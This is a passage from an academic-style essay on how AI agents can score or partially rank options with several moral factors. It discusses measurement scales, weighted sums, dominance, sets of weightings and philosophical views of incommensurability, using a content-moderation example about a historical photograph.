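| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | A |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | B |

All three codings put the grades in the right order, so on an ordinal scale none is more correct than the others. A has the higher total only if the step from good to excellent is larger than the step from poor to fair, and we can't tell from the four words whether it is. Coding the grades as 1, 2, 3 and 4 also involves an assumption, that all the steps are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about surveys in which people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Moving from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in conviction as moving from 6 to 7.

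If the grades did form an interval scale, the permitted changes to the numbers would not change which option wins. For example, doubling the numbers in the second coding and adding 3 gives 5, 7, 9 and 13, and A still wins, by 18 to 16. But according to *Basic Measurement Theory*, whether a scale is an interval scale does not depend on the experimenter's whims, so a designer cannot create one by declaring it. Someone has to find a way to compare the sizes of the steps between grades.

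Stevens wrote that, strictly, nobody should calculate means on an ordinal scale, although a median is safe because the middle item stays in the middle under any change that keeps the order. But he saw no point in outlawing means, and allowed them a "pragmatic sanction" because in many cases they had led to fruitful results. He noted that the error depends on how unequal the steps between ranks are.

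This indulgence is harder to justify for moral scores. A designer can test a coding on cases where the right ranking is obvious, but in many of these cases one option dominates the other, so every coding that keeps the grades in order ranks them correctly. For example, an option that is good on the first factor and poor on the second ranks below both A and B under every such coding. Passing these tests is therefore no evidence that a coding ranks A and B correctly against each other.

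### Which rankings have a score

In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes divide the theory of measurement into two problems. The existence problem is whether any numbers fit the observed relations, and the uniqueness problem is how far those relations determine the numbers.

Numerical scores can represent any complete ranking of a finite list of options. One way is to score each option by how many options it is at least as good as, counting itself. In Ashraf's case, if we leave out the destruction of Nineveh (x), the destruction of Iraq (z) gets 1. The two attacks that each kill a thousand people (y and w) get 3, because each is at least as good as itself, the other attack and z. These numbers form only an ordinal scale, so replacing 1 and 3 with 0 and 500 would give the same ranking.

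The method fails when the ranking is incomplete. If we put x back, it gets 2, because it is at least as good as itself and z. The scores then rank the deaths of a thousand people above the loss of the city, a judgement that Ashraf never made. No other number for x would help, because it would still be larger than, smaller than or equal to the number for y. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes this point about artificial agents that maximise a single function of several objectives. Such a function exists only if the ranking is complete, so these agents cannot represent two options as unranked.

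Single numbers cannot always represent a complete ranking of infinitely many options. Suppose two factors can each take any real value and the first has lexical priority. Each value of the first factor then needs its own stretch of the number line for the options that differ only on the second. These stretches cannot overlap, and the line has too few separate stretches for all the real numbers. Lexicographic utilities, which Benavoli and colleagues use for shutdown, avoid the problem by giving each option a list of numbers. A machine with a finite set of options can always use single numbers instead, but it may need new ones whenever the options change.

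### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum requires much more than a complete ranking. Each option x gets the score

S(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

where vᵢ(x) is the option's value on factor i and wᵢ is the weight of that factor.

Addition has a physical meaning for length, because laying two rods end to end adds their lengths. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that all measurement ultimately rests on operations of this kind and that psychology had none. Ethics seems to have none either, since nobody can lay a unit of dignity next to a unit of historical memory. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that measurement does not require such an operation, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky made this result part of a general theory in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

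Luce and Suppes explain this method, additive conjoint measurement. It starts from a complete ranking of combinations of factors, without any numbers. If the ranking meets certain conditions, one can assign a number to each level of each factor so that the sums for the combinations reproduce the ranking.

One condition is independence. Let a and b be levels of the first factor and x and y levels of the second. Then

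(a, x) ≽ (b, x) exactly when (a, y) ≽ (b, y)

and the same holds with the factors exchanged. Which level of a factor is better must not depend on the other factor.

This can fail in content moderation. Public-domain status (f5) plausibly favours leaving up a historical photograph, because the public has a claim to it. It does not favour leaving up a photograph of a naked child with no historical value, and may even be a reason for concern, because anyone is free to copy the picture. No single weight on f5 fits both posts. A designer could add a separate factor for historical documents in the public domain, but then the score is no longer a sum over the original factors.

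Independence alone does not guarantee that a sum exists. With two factors, the ranking must also satisfy the Thomsen condition:

if (a, z) ties with (c, y), and (c, x) ties with (b, z), then (a, x) ties with (b, y).

Suppose that people judge photographs by historical importance and by how many viewers they distress. They consider a landmark photograph that distresses some viewers as good to publish as a notable one that distresses few. They consider a notable photograph that distresses many viewers as good as a minor one that distresses some. Any additive score then makes a landmark photograph that distresses many viewers as good as a minor one that distresses few, as the Thomsen condition requires. Someone who accepts the first two judgements but rejects the third cannot express their view as a sum, whatever weights they choose. Luce and Suppes note that with three or more factors, a suitably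 general form of independence already implies the Thomsen condition.

The ranking must also have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough small steps on one factor can match any difference on another. Lexical priority violates this property. Finally, the factors must have enough levels to make these comparisons possible.

A ranking that passes all of these tests gives the factors a common unit. A designer may move the zero of each factor separately, but any change of unit must apply to all the factors. The unit comes from the trade-offs, since two differences on separate factors are equal in size when they exactly offset each other.

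A weight therefore means nothing without specified units. If a designer measures distress in thousands of viewers and then switches to single viewers without changing the weight, distress counts a thousand times as much. Similarly, "dignity has a weight of 2" becomes a moral claim only when the designer states how large a gain in something else would offset a given loss of dignity.

### Weighting the moderation case

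The moderation table contains only signs, so a weighted sum needs numbers for them. We can code plus as 1, neutral as 0 and minus as −1, and give f3 (the photo of a naked child) the weight w and the other two factors the weight 1. The scores are

O1 (censor): w + 0 − 1 = w − 1

O2 (leave up): −w + 1 + 1 = 2 − w

The options tie at w = 1.5, where the designer gives the child's nudity one and a half times the importance of the photograph's historical value. Leaving the post up ranks higher at any smaller w, and censoring it does at any larger w.

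The weight also affects what the agent may do. Under the rule that permits options with positive scores, both options are permissible only if w lies between 1 and 2. The agent must leave the post up if w is 1 or less, and censor it if w is 2 or more.

The tipping point also depends on the coding. A designer who thinks doing harm matters more than doing good might code a minus as −2. O1 then scores w − 2 and O2 scores 2 − 2w, and they tie at w = 4/3. With w = 1.4, the original coding ranks O2 first and the new one ranks O1 first. Publishing the weights alone does not make such a system transparent, because the numbers assigned to the signs can also change the decision.

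### Four conditions on combining values

Baum and Slavkovik do not require a weighted sum. They define a value aggregation function as any function v that takes a finite list of moral values, returns a single value and meets at least these four conditions:

- **Idempotence.** A single value stays as it is: v(x) = x.
- **Neutrality.** Adding a morally neutral value changes nothing.
- **Positive responsiveness.** Adding a morally positive value increases the result.
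- **Pareto.** If two lists differ in only one position, the list with the higher value there gets a result at least as high.

(Mathematicians usually define idempotence more strictly, so that any number of copies of x must also return x. A sum would fail that version.)

They call these constraints minimal and widely accepted. They mention four typical ways of combining numbers: the sum, the average, the maximum and the minimum. Only the sum meets all the constraints when zero is the neutral value. For real numbers, the sum of a single value is that value, adding zero doesn't change the sum, adding a positive value increases it, and raising one of its terms never lowers it. This remains true with weights, as long as the designer multiplies each value by its weight before applying v.

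The average fails neutrality, because adding 0 to a list containing only 1 lowers the average to 0.5. An option would look worse just because the designer had listed an irrelevant factor. The maximum fails positive responsiveness, because adding 1 to a list that already contains 3 leaves the maximum at 3. The minimum fails that condition too, because adding 1 to a list containing only 3 lowers the minimum to 1.

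Many rules besides adding the values meet all four conditions. For example, we could add the cubes of the values and take the cube root. Under the sum, an option with the values 3 and 3 ranks above one with 4 and 0, because it scores 6 rather than 4. The cube rule reverses this ranking, giving the first option about 3.8 and the second 4. As in the example of the grades, the result depends on the spacing of the numbers.

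More worryingly, the conditions barely constrain how to treat harm. For example, a function that returns the sum of the positive values if there are any, and the lowest value otherwise, meets all four conditions. Yet it gives an option with the values 1 and −1,000 a score of 1. This is possible because positive responsiveness has no counterpart for negative values. Neutrality and Pareto together ensure only that adding a negative value never raises the score. A designer who wants every harm to count needs a fifth condition, that adding a negative value always lowers the score.

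A more basic problem is that no function on [−1, 1] meets Baum and Slavkovik's conditions, although they say that "without loss of generality" the moral values may form an interval such as [0, 1] or [−1, 1]. Idempotence requires v(1) = 1. Since 1 is a positive value, positive responsiveness requires v(1, 1) to be greater than v(1), but the interval contains no number greater than 1. The same argument rules out [0, 1] if 1 counts as positive.

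The simplest repair is to use all the real numbers. A designer who wants bounded scores can exclude the endpoints and combine two values x and y by the formula

v(x, y) = (x + y) / (1 + xy)

applying it again for each further value. Two values of 0.5 then give 0.8, and no list ever reaches 1. Physicists use this formula to add velocities in special relativity, with the speed of light as 1. Luce and Suppes mention velocity as a quantity whose usual numbers do not simply add up, although a change of scale turns the combination into ordinary addition. The bounded score therefore ranks options exactly as a sum of rescaled values would.

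Another repair is to add the values normally and limit the total to between −1 and 1. This weakens positive responsiveness, since an option with one perfect value then ties with an option that has ten.

### The balanced option that no weights select

Suppose the moderation agent could also blur the child's body and leave the rest of the photograph visible. We can score each option from 0 to 10 on dignity and on historical memory. Censoring gets (10, 0), leaving the post up gets (0, 10) and blurring gets (4, 4).

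No option dominates blurring, since censoring is worse for historical memory and leaving the post up is worse for dignity. Yet a weighted sum never ranks blurring first. Let the weights be p for dignity and 1 − p for historical memory, with p between 0 and 1. Blurring always scores 4, while censoring scores 10p and leaving the post up scores 10(1 − p). The last two scores add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, which is higher than blurring's 4.

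This is a small case of a general limitation that Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* as an objection to training AI systems on a single reward. The undominated options form a frontier, and where the frontier bends inwards, no choice of weights gives an option the highest weighted sum. Here, blurring, at (4, 4), lies below the straight line that joins the other two options. If it were worth (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it.

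Whether this counts against weighted sums depends on what the numbers mean. If 10 points of dignity are two and a half times as valuable as 4 points, and gains on one factor can make up for losses on the other, then blurring, at (4, 4), is worse than at least one of the extremes and a weighted sum should not select it. But if the scores are only ordinal, we may replace each one with its square root. Blurring then gets 2 + 2 = 4 and the other options get about 3.2 each, so a sum with equal weights selects blurring.

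A designer who is confident of the numbers but cares about balance can rank the options by the lower of their two scores. That score is 4 for blurring and 0 for the others, so blurring comes first. This formula violates two of Baum and Slavkovik's conditions, neutrality and positive responsiveness, but it still gives each option a single score. The example is therefore an objection to adding fixed scores, but not to other ways of producing a single score.

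### Criticism and defence of single scores

Bao and colleagues also object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension hide a serious violation on another. With equal weights, an answer that scores 9 for helpfulness and −4 for safety gets the same total as one that scores 3 and 2. Their example is a cybersecurity expert who asks a model for code to analyse vulnerabilities. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether the model's answer is safe but useless, or useful but in breach of a rule that should always take precedence. They recommend reporting the values separately and giving hard constraints lexical priority.

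To show that current methods miss such conflicts, Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which values clashed, people could reasonably disagree or important information was missing. Of the 364 responses from four models, only 13.7% handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. Bao and colleagues present the test as a demonstration, not a benchmark. It gives little evidence about single scores in particular, because it did not compare the four models with models trained to keep the values separate.

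Part of the objection also concerns reporting. A system that ranks by a total can still store the scores that went into it, so an auditor could find the −4. But storing that score does not change the ranking. If no amount of helpfulness should make up for that violation, the designer needs lexical priority or a limit on safety scores.

Wang describes a self-driving car that chooses among possible paths by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car performs reliably in test scenarios. Wang calls the result "pragmatic, not normative", because nobody claims that the weights represent a morally defensible judgement about how to distribute risk among road users, even though the car's choices do distribute it.

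Defenders of numerical scores can also use this example to support their view. The car has to take some path, and every path trades one person's risk against another's convenience. The trade-off would remain without the numbers, and writing them down at least lets critics dispute them.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering makes a related case for precision in machine ethics. It argues that people readily accept a rule such as "do not kill" because it leaves so much open to interpretation. Giving the rule an exact meaning ends the universal agreement, because it exposes disagreements that the vague wording had concealed.

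The essay also argues for continuous scales over thresholds when judging how much moral standing a creature has. A threshold can treat two nearly identical creatures very differently, as the robot's one-metre limit does with two nearly identical tasks. But a continuous scale may be only ordinal, so this argument does not justify adding up the numbers.

Organ allocation is the defence's best example. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US records to simulate hundreds of policies for how far a donated liver should travel. One policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Someone has to get the first offer of each liver, so any policy determines how much distance counts against urgency, even if nobody writes the penalty down. Because these policies used explicit numbers, the researchers could estimate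 each one's effect on total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distances.

They identified the policies that others dominated on these outcomes and left policymakers to choose among the rest, rather than combining the outcomes into another score. A single score ranked the patients, while a factor-by-factor comparison narrowed down the scoring rules. The two approaches can therefore work together, since people can compare the separate values when they have time to argue and rely on a score when someone must decide quickly.

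The moderation agent cannot avoid a trade-off either. If it leaves the "Napalm Girl" post up, then under the original coding it acts as if w were at most 1.5, whether or not anyone chose a weight. But that decision is consistent with both w = 0.3 and w = 1.2, so the need to act does not justify an exact number. A designer could keep the whole range of weights, which is the idea behind rankings that use several weightings at once.

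Further decisions would narrow the range. Suppose the agent censors a similar photograph that is also a historical document but is still under copyright, so that f5 is neutral for both options. Censoring then scores w − 1 and leaving the post up scores 1 − w, which means w must be at least 1. Together, the two decisions place w between 1 and 1.5. If later decisions left no possible value for w, either the agent would be inconsistent or its designers would be relying on something that a weighted sum of these factors cannot express.

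## Building a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked

If a designer keeps a range of weights instead of choosing one, the agent can rank one option above another when it scores higher under every weight in the range. If the order changes with the weight, the pair stays unranked. A designer can also build a partial ranking from dominance, which compares options factor by factor without weights, or from a single score, if the agent ignores differences below a set size.

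### Dominance

Dominance requires only a list of factors and an ordering of the options on each one. The factors don't need a common unit, so one factor can be measured in numbers and another in grades. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner whose inputs would suit this method, because each moral consideration has its own measure of worth and its own ordering. For act utilitarianism, for example, worth is a real number that records utility gained or lost.

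A program compares two options on each factor. If one is better on at least one factor and worse on none, it ranks higher. If neither is better on any factor, they tie. If each is better on some factor, the program leaves them unranked, as with censoring the post (O1) and leaving it up (O2).

Suppose the moderation agent could also censor the post and block every other copy of the photograph on the platform (O3). O3 gets a plus on f3 (the photo of a naked child) and a minus on both f5 (public domain) and f6 (historical document). O1 has the same marks except for a neutral on f5, so O1 dominates O3. Anyone who accepts these marks and gives f5 any weight should rank O1 above O3.

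The marks are coarse, however. Blocking every copy (O3) presumably protects the child's dignity more than removing one post does, but both options get a plus on f3. A finer scale would put O3 ahead on that factor and leave the pair unranked.

According to *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), the main advantage of dominance is that users need not supply any parameters, such as weights or priorities. But an option can remain undominated because it is best on one factor, however bad it is on the others. In a search for small, accurate predictive models, for example, a tiny model with a large error tends to remain undominated, although no user would accept it. Wang gives a starker example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Dominance leaves this pair unranked if enjoying cake is one of the factors.

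Dominance also misses ties between options with different strengths. Someone may consider three apples and four oranges exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges. Dominance still leaves the two bundles unranked, because the first has more apples and the second has more oranges.

### Why more factors mean fewer ranked pairs

Adding a factor can break an existing dominance, but it can create a new one only between options that tied on all the earlier factors. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives an example with cars, in which a Lincoln joins the undominated set when the comparison includes a further objective. The set may also stay the same, or shrink if the new objective separates two options that had tied, so the book's claim that new objectives always enlarge it is slightly too strong.

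Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate how quickly dominance loses its power. Suppose two options never tie on a factor, each is equally likely to be better on it, and the factors are independent. With m factors, the chance that a given option wins on all of them is 1/2ᵐ. Either option could be the winner, so the chance that one dominates the other is twice that:

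1/2ᵐ⁻¹

This is a half for two factors, a quarter for three and 1/64 for seven.

Allmendinger and colleagues also counted undominated solutions in randomly generated test problems. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the solutions were undominated. The share rose to about 50% with seven objectives and to more than 99% with twenty.

Moral factors are rarely independent. Dominance ranks more pairs when options that do well on one factor tend to do well on the others, and fewer when they tend to do worse on the others, as is often the case with privacy and free expression.

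In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot responses from two AI training datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. For each of 21 principles, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which response followed the principle better, or answer that neither did. They call the result consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, which is dominance on a three-valued scale. They call it conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either.

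Only 15–20% of the pairs were in conflict, so dominance would order or tie the other 80–85%. With 21 independent factors and no ties, it would rank about one pair in a million. The observed share is much higher, probably because many of the principles overlap, such as rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism, and because a principle on which GPT-4o has no preference cannot stop one option from dominating another. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would reduce indifference but probably increase conflict.

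The human annotators often went against the consensus, choosing the dominated response in 28.9% of the consensus cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would describe such choices as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some responses, or the annotators may have cared about something not on the list of principles. The last possibility is the most serious for a ranking by dominance, since an option can appear dominated only because the designer left out the factor on which it is better.

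### Agreement among weightings

The second construction needs values for every option on every factor, as a weighted sum does, and a set of admissible weightings. Writing S_w(x) for the score of option x under weighting w, the rule is

x ≽ y exactly when S_w(x) ≥ S_w(y) for every admissible w

In the moderation case, O1 scores w − 1 and O2 scores 2 − w, where w is the weight on f3. If the admissible weights run from 1 to 2, O2 is ahead by 1 at w = 1 and O1 is ahead by 1 at w = 2, so the pair is unranked. If they run from 0.5 to 1.4, O2 is ahead by 2 at w = 0.5 and by 0.2 at w = 1.4. Its lead changes linearly with w, so O2 is ahead throughout the range and ranks first.

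Choosing the set of weightings is itself a moral judgement. Raising the upper limit from 1.4 to 1.6 takes it past the tipping point of 1.5 and leaves the pair unranked. A designer who wanted posts like this to stay up could set the limit at 1.4 and still claim to have taken no side on the exact weight. A set with a single weighting gives a complete ranking, while a set with every possible non-negative weighting gives exactly the dominance ranking, because if an option is worse on even one factor, some weighting in the set puts all the weight on that factor.

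The range from 0.5 to 1.4 also leaves two other judgements unstated: the weights on f5 and f6 are fixed at 1, and a minus is coded as −1. If a minus is coded as −2 instead, O1 comes out ahead at w = 1.4, so a designer who accepts both codings must leave the pair unranked.

If each weight has its own range, a program can test a pair without trying every combination. To test whether O2 is at least as good as O1, it gives the factors that favour O2 their lowest weights and the factors that favour O1 their highest. Suppose f3 keeps its range of 0.5 to 1.4, and f5 and f6 can each have any weight from 0.8 to 1.2. O2 leads by 1 on f5 and by 2 on f6, and trails by 2 on f3. In the worst case for O2, its lead is

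0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 − 1.4 × 2 = −0.4

so O2 is not at least as good under every weighting. O1 fails the same test by a wider margin, and the pair is unranked.

### Sets of utility functions

In economics, Sen developed this approach as the intersection of orderings, which keeps only the comparisons that all the orderings in a set share. Economists also reached it by studying utility theory without the assumption that people can rank everything. In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that a single utility function could still agree with every preference a person has. But like any single score, such a function doesn't show which pairs were unranked.

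A set of functions solves this problem. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) consider rankings of lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. They keep the standard conditions other than completeness. For example, the ranking must be transitive, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions must not change how they compare. There is then a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility (the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes) is at least as high on every function in the set. If the ranking is complete, one function is enough.

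The theorem shows that a designer who accepts these conditions can represent any such ranking by agreement among scores. It does not show which scores to use, because it starts from a ranking that already exists. The utility functions also do not have to be weighted sums of the designer's factors.

With this kind of agreement, one option can rank above another even if some functions in the set make them tie. The two moderation decisions at the end of the previous section put w between 1 and 1.5. O2 ranks above O1 because it is ahead throughout this range except at 1.5, where they tie. A stricter rule that required O2 to be ahead under every weighting would not rank it above O1. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identifies the rankings that a suitably limited (compact) set of functions can represent in this stricter way, with every function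 preserving both strict preferences and ties.

Wang proposes an AI agent that contains several reward models, each with slightly different weights on the same objectives. If every model gave the same option the higher score, the agent would prefer that option, and if every model scored two options equally, it would be indifferent. If their rankings differed, the agent would classify the choice as hard. Wang adapts this idea from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible ways of ranking options to the members of a jury. Wang does not test the proposal.

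Wang distinguishes it from robust optimisation, an engineering method that uses continuous ranges of weights, partly because the reward models are separate and precise. For weighted sums, this difference need not affect the ranking. Two models with w = 0.5 and w = 1.4 rank every pair the same way as the whole range between them.

### Learning systems that keep many weightings

Recent work on multi-objective reinforcement learning also uses sets of weightings. In this kind of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error and receives a separate reward for each objective. It learns a policy, a rule for how to act in each situation, and each policy has a list of expected total rewards, one per objective. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) explains that these lists only partially order the policies, so researchers define the best policies by dominance. It also notes that small adjustments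 to the weights can change an agent's behaviour drastically.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) trains a driving system for heavy vehicles on safety, time and energy use. It tries to learn a small set of policies that contains a best one for every weighting of these goals, instead of fixing the weights. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input. It learns from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and the preferred piece can change with the weights.

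Both systems apply one weighting at a time. Once someone supplies that weighting, the ranking is complete, so neither system leaves a pair unranked when it acts.

A system that keeps only a best policy for each weighting can discard undominated policies. Blurring the photograph, which scored (4, 4) for dignity and historical memory, is undominated, but the system would discard it because it isn't the best policy under any weighting. Agreement within a narrow range of weightings can also rule out blurring. If the weight p on dignity must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, censoring and leaving the post up always score at least 4.5, so both rank above blurring.

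*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies restricted sets of this kind, with weightings close to equal weights. It proves that if the set is small enough, any policy that is best for a weighting in it is undominated, even when the system has to estimate the rewards. The proof shows that every objective keeps a weight above zero in terms of the true rewards. If an objective had zero weight, a dominated policy could tie for first place with one that is better on that objective and equally good on the others.

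### Scores with a margin

The third construction uses a margin and one score for each option. An option ranks above another if its score is higher by at least the margin. Options with equal scores tie, and all other pairs are unranked.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, introduced rankings of this kind because people cannot perceive every difference in utility. If 401 cups of coffee contain from one to five cubes of sugar, increasing by a hundredth of a cube per cup, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who likes one cube prefers the first cup to the last. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth and the Market* concludes that indifference cannot be transitive if people have any threshold of perception. The standard model of choice is therefore an idealisation that sets the threshold to zero.

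Suppose a ranking leaves two options unranked when their scores differ by less than a margin of 1, and three options score 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The middle option is unranked against both of the others, but the option at 1.2 ranks above the option at 0. A program that recorded unranked pairs as ties would contradict itself, because two options that tie with the same third option should also tie with each other. Leaving small differences unranked can also allow a gradual decline. If a moderation policy's score falls by 0.6 with each revision, no revision ranks below the one before it, although the policy is 1.2 worse after two revisions. Comparing each revision with the original policy as well would reveal the loss.

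The margin has a fixed meaning only if the scores form an interval scale, because stretching part of the scale would change which pairs differ by enough to be ranked. Its size also needs a justification. If O1 has 3 moral points and O2 has 4, a margin of 1 ranks O2 first and a margin of 1.5 leaves the pair unranked. The likely error in the scores would be a reasonable basis for choosing the margin.

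A margin works less well when options are unranked because they serve different values. Ashraf could not rank the loss of Nineveh against a thousand deaths. Suppose he also could not rank it against 900 or 1,100 deaths, although he ranked fewer deaths above more. The scores for 900, 1,000 and 1,100 deaths would then each have to be at least one margin from the next, which puts the first and last at least two margins apart. Nineveh's score could not be less than one margin from both, so the rule would rank the city's loss against at least one of them. Requiring agreement among weightings avoids this problem. If the city is worth anywhere from 500 to 2,000 lives, depending on which admissible weighting is used, its loss is unranked against all three death tolls.

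### Information, ranked pairs and computing cost

The table compares the constructions for n options and m factors. The shares are calculated for random options, not drawn from real moral decisions.

| | Dominance | Agreement among weightings | Score with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | order of the options on each factor | values on each factor and a set of weightings | one interval score per option and a margin |
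| Share of pairs ranked | 50% with two independent factors, 1.6% with seven | 87% with two factors and p from 0.4 to 0.6 | 81% with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a margin of 1 |
| Computing cost | up to m comparisons per pair | about m multiplications per test if each weight has its own range | n scores and one sort |

The figure for agreement holds when the values on the two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, it would fall to 50%, the same as for dominance.

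With 1,000 options and 20 factors, checking all 499,500 pairs for dominance takes up to about 10 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem when a machine has to search for its options, as in route planning. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the number of undominated solutions to such problems can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

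A margin rule can leave a pair unranked even when one option dominates the other. With a margin of 1, for example, an option that is better by 0.1 on a single factor and equal on the rest is not ranked higher. A designer can combine the two rules and rank an option higher if it either dominates or leads by the margin. When the score is a weighted sum with positive weights, the combined rule cannot produce a circle like the one in the robot's ranking of tasks, because a dominating option always has the higher score.

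## What it means when neither option ranks above the other

Two options that a program leaves unranked need not be equally good. The standard argument for this uses Jean-Paul Sartre's account of one of his students, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying home to care for his mother. In Wang's retelling, the student had good estimates of how much he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, but he still found neither option better than the other.

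Suppose the army then offers him a posting in which he could contribute slightly more. The small-improvement argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Joining in the original posting is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining in the new posting is better than joining in the original one.
3. Joining in the new posting is not better than staying.
4. Therefore, joining in the original posting and staying are not equally good.

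The conclusion follows by transitivity. If joining in the original posting were exactly as good as staying, anything better than joining would also be better than staying, which would contradict premise 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Luce presented a version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

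Regret about a choice does not show that neither option ranks above the other. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one scoop of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Similarly, an agent that leaves the "Napalm Girl" post up compromises a woman's dignity even if leaving it up is clearly the better option.

### A small improvement to censoring

If the weight w on f3 (the photo of a naked child) can be anything from 1 to 2, censoring the post (O1) and leaving it up (O2) are unranked, because O1's lead over O2 is 2w − 3, which runs from −1 to 1. If the agent could also send the poster an explanation, adding 0.2 to O1's score under every weighting, the improved option would rank above O1. But its lead over O2 would run from −0.8 to 1.2, so those two would still be unranked. This shows that O1 and O2 were not tied. If the designer had fixed w at 1.5, they would have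 tied, and the extra 0.2 would have put O1 ahead. With the full range of weights, O1 needs an improvement of at least 1 point to rank above O2.

The weight w may have a range because the designer does not know the correct weight, because "better" is too vague to fix one, or because there is no correct weight. The scores are the same in each case, so they cannot be used to tell which reason applies.

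Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, distinguishes three traditional views of hard comparisons. They differ over the claim that one option is better or the two are equally good. Epistemicists think the claim is true, although we may be unable to find out which relation holds. Incomparabilists think it is false. Those who blame vagueness think it is neither true nor false. Chang rejects all three views in favour of a fourth relation.

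### Ignorance

Epistemicists attribute the small-improvement judgements to ignorance. Someone who lifts two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier still won't be able to tell after adding a sock to one of them, even though both have definite weights. Similarly, the student may know only that he can't tell whether the new posting is better than staying. The argument needs premise 3, which is the stronger claim that the new posting is not better.

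Wang objects that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what would happen to the war effort and to his mother. An epistemicist can reply that such predictions leave out a moral fact about how much the war effort matters compared with his mother. This reply is consistent, but it assumes an exact exchange rate that no further fact about the war or the mother would reveal. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field reject it and attribute the difficulty to the values themselves.

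### Vagueness

John Broome's explanation is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't determine which they are. If it is similarly indeterminate whether joining is better than staying, premise 1 of the small-improvement argument is not true, because it includes the claim that joining is not better.

On this view, each weight between 1 and 2 is one way of making "better" precise. On a common treatment of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true at every such weight. "O1 is better than O2" is then neither true nor false, but "O1 is better than, worse than or as good as O2" is true, because one of the three relations holds at each weight. A designer can therefore require weightings to agree and still accept that the three relations cover every case.

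The view is attractive mainly because we already accept that some words are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we don't need a further kind of relation between values.

Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, meaning cases where it is definitely false that either option is better or that the two are equally good. Improving the student's posting step by step would eventually make joining clearly better than staying. If some of these postings were incommensurable with staying, the point at which joining became better would surely be vague. Around that point, staying would definitely not be better, and it would be indeterminate whether joining was. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that joining is then definitely better, because it is false that staying is better but not false that joining is. This contradicts the vagueness of the boundary, so he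 concludes that no postings are incommensurable with staying.

The collapsing principle is the weak point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have produced many counterexamples to it, and the moderation case can be adapted to give another. Suppose two ways of leaving the post up are morally alike except that one credits the photographer, and it is borderline whether giving credit matters morally. Omitting the credit is definitely not morally better. The principle then implies that including it is definitely morally better, but whether it is better should also be borderline.

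Some philosophers have defended modified versions of the principle, and the argument from economy does not depend on it. But without the principle, vagueness and incommensurability can coexist. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on Broome's argument and presents a formal model that includes both.

### Incomparability

Raz holds that in cases like the two careers, it is false that one option is better and also false that they are equally good. He also argues from the case of someone offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. People typically find such offers insulting, partly, Raz thinks, because being capable of companionship requires believing that companionship and money are incommensurable. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. He thinks such a person has only chosen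 a different kind of life.

Chang objects that whether two goods are incommensurable would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Raz can accept this, because he thinks the convention makes the relationship possible. The reply works less well for content moderation, because moderators regularly have to compare dignity with historical memory, and doing so does not disqualify anyone from valuing either. Raz's case for calling O1 and O2 incomparable therefore rests on the small-improvement argument, which the other views also try to explain.

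### Parity

Chang accepts that sometimes neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. They may be "on a par", which is a fourth way for two things to compare. Some philosophers define "incomparable" to mean that none of the usual three relations (better, worse and equally good) holds, which would rule out parity by definition. Chang replies that someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook equality and call two equally good things incomparable, and that those who recognise only three relations may have made the same mistake.

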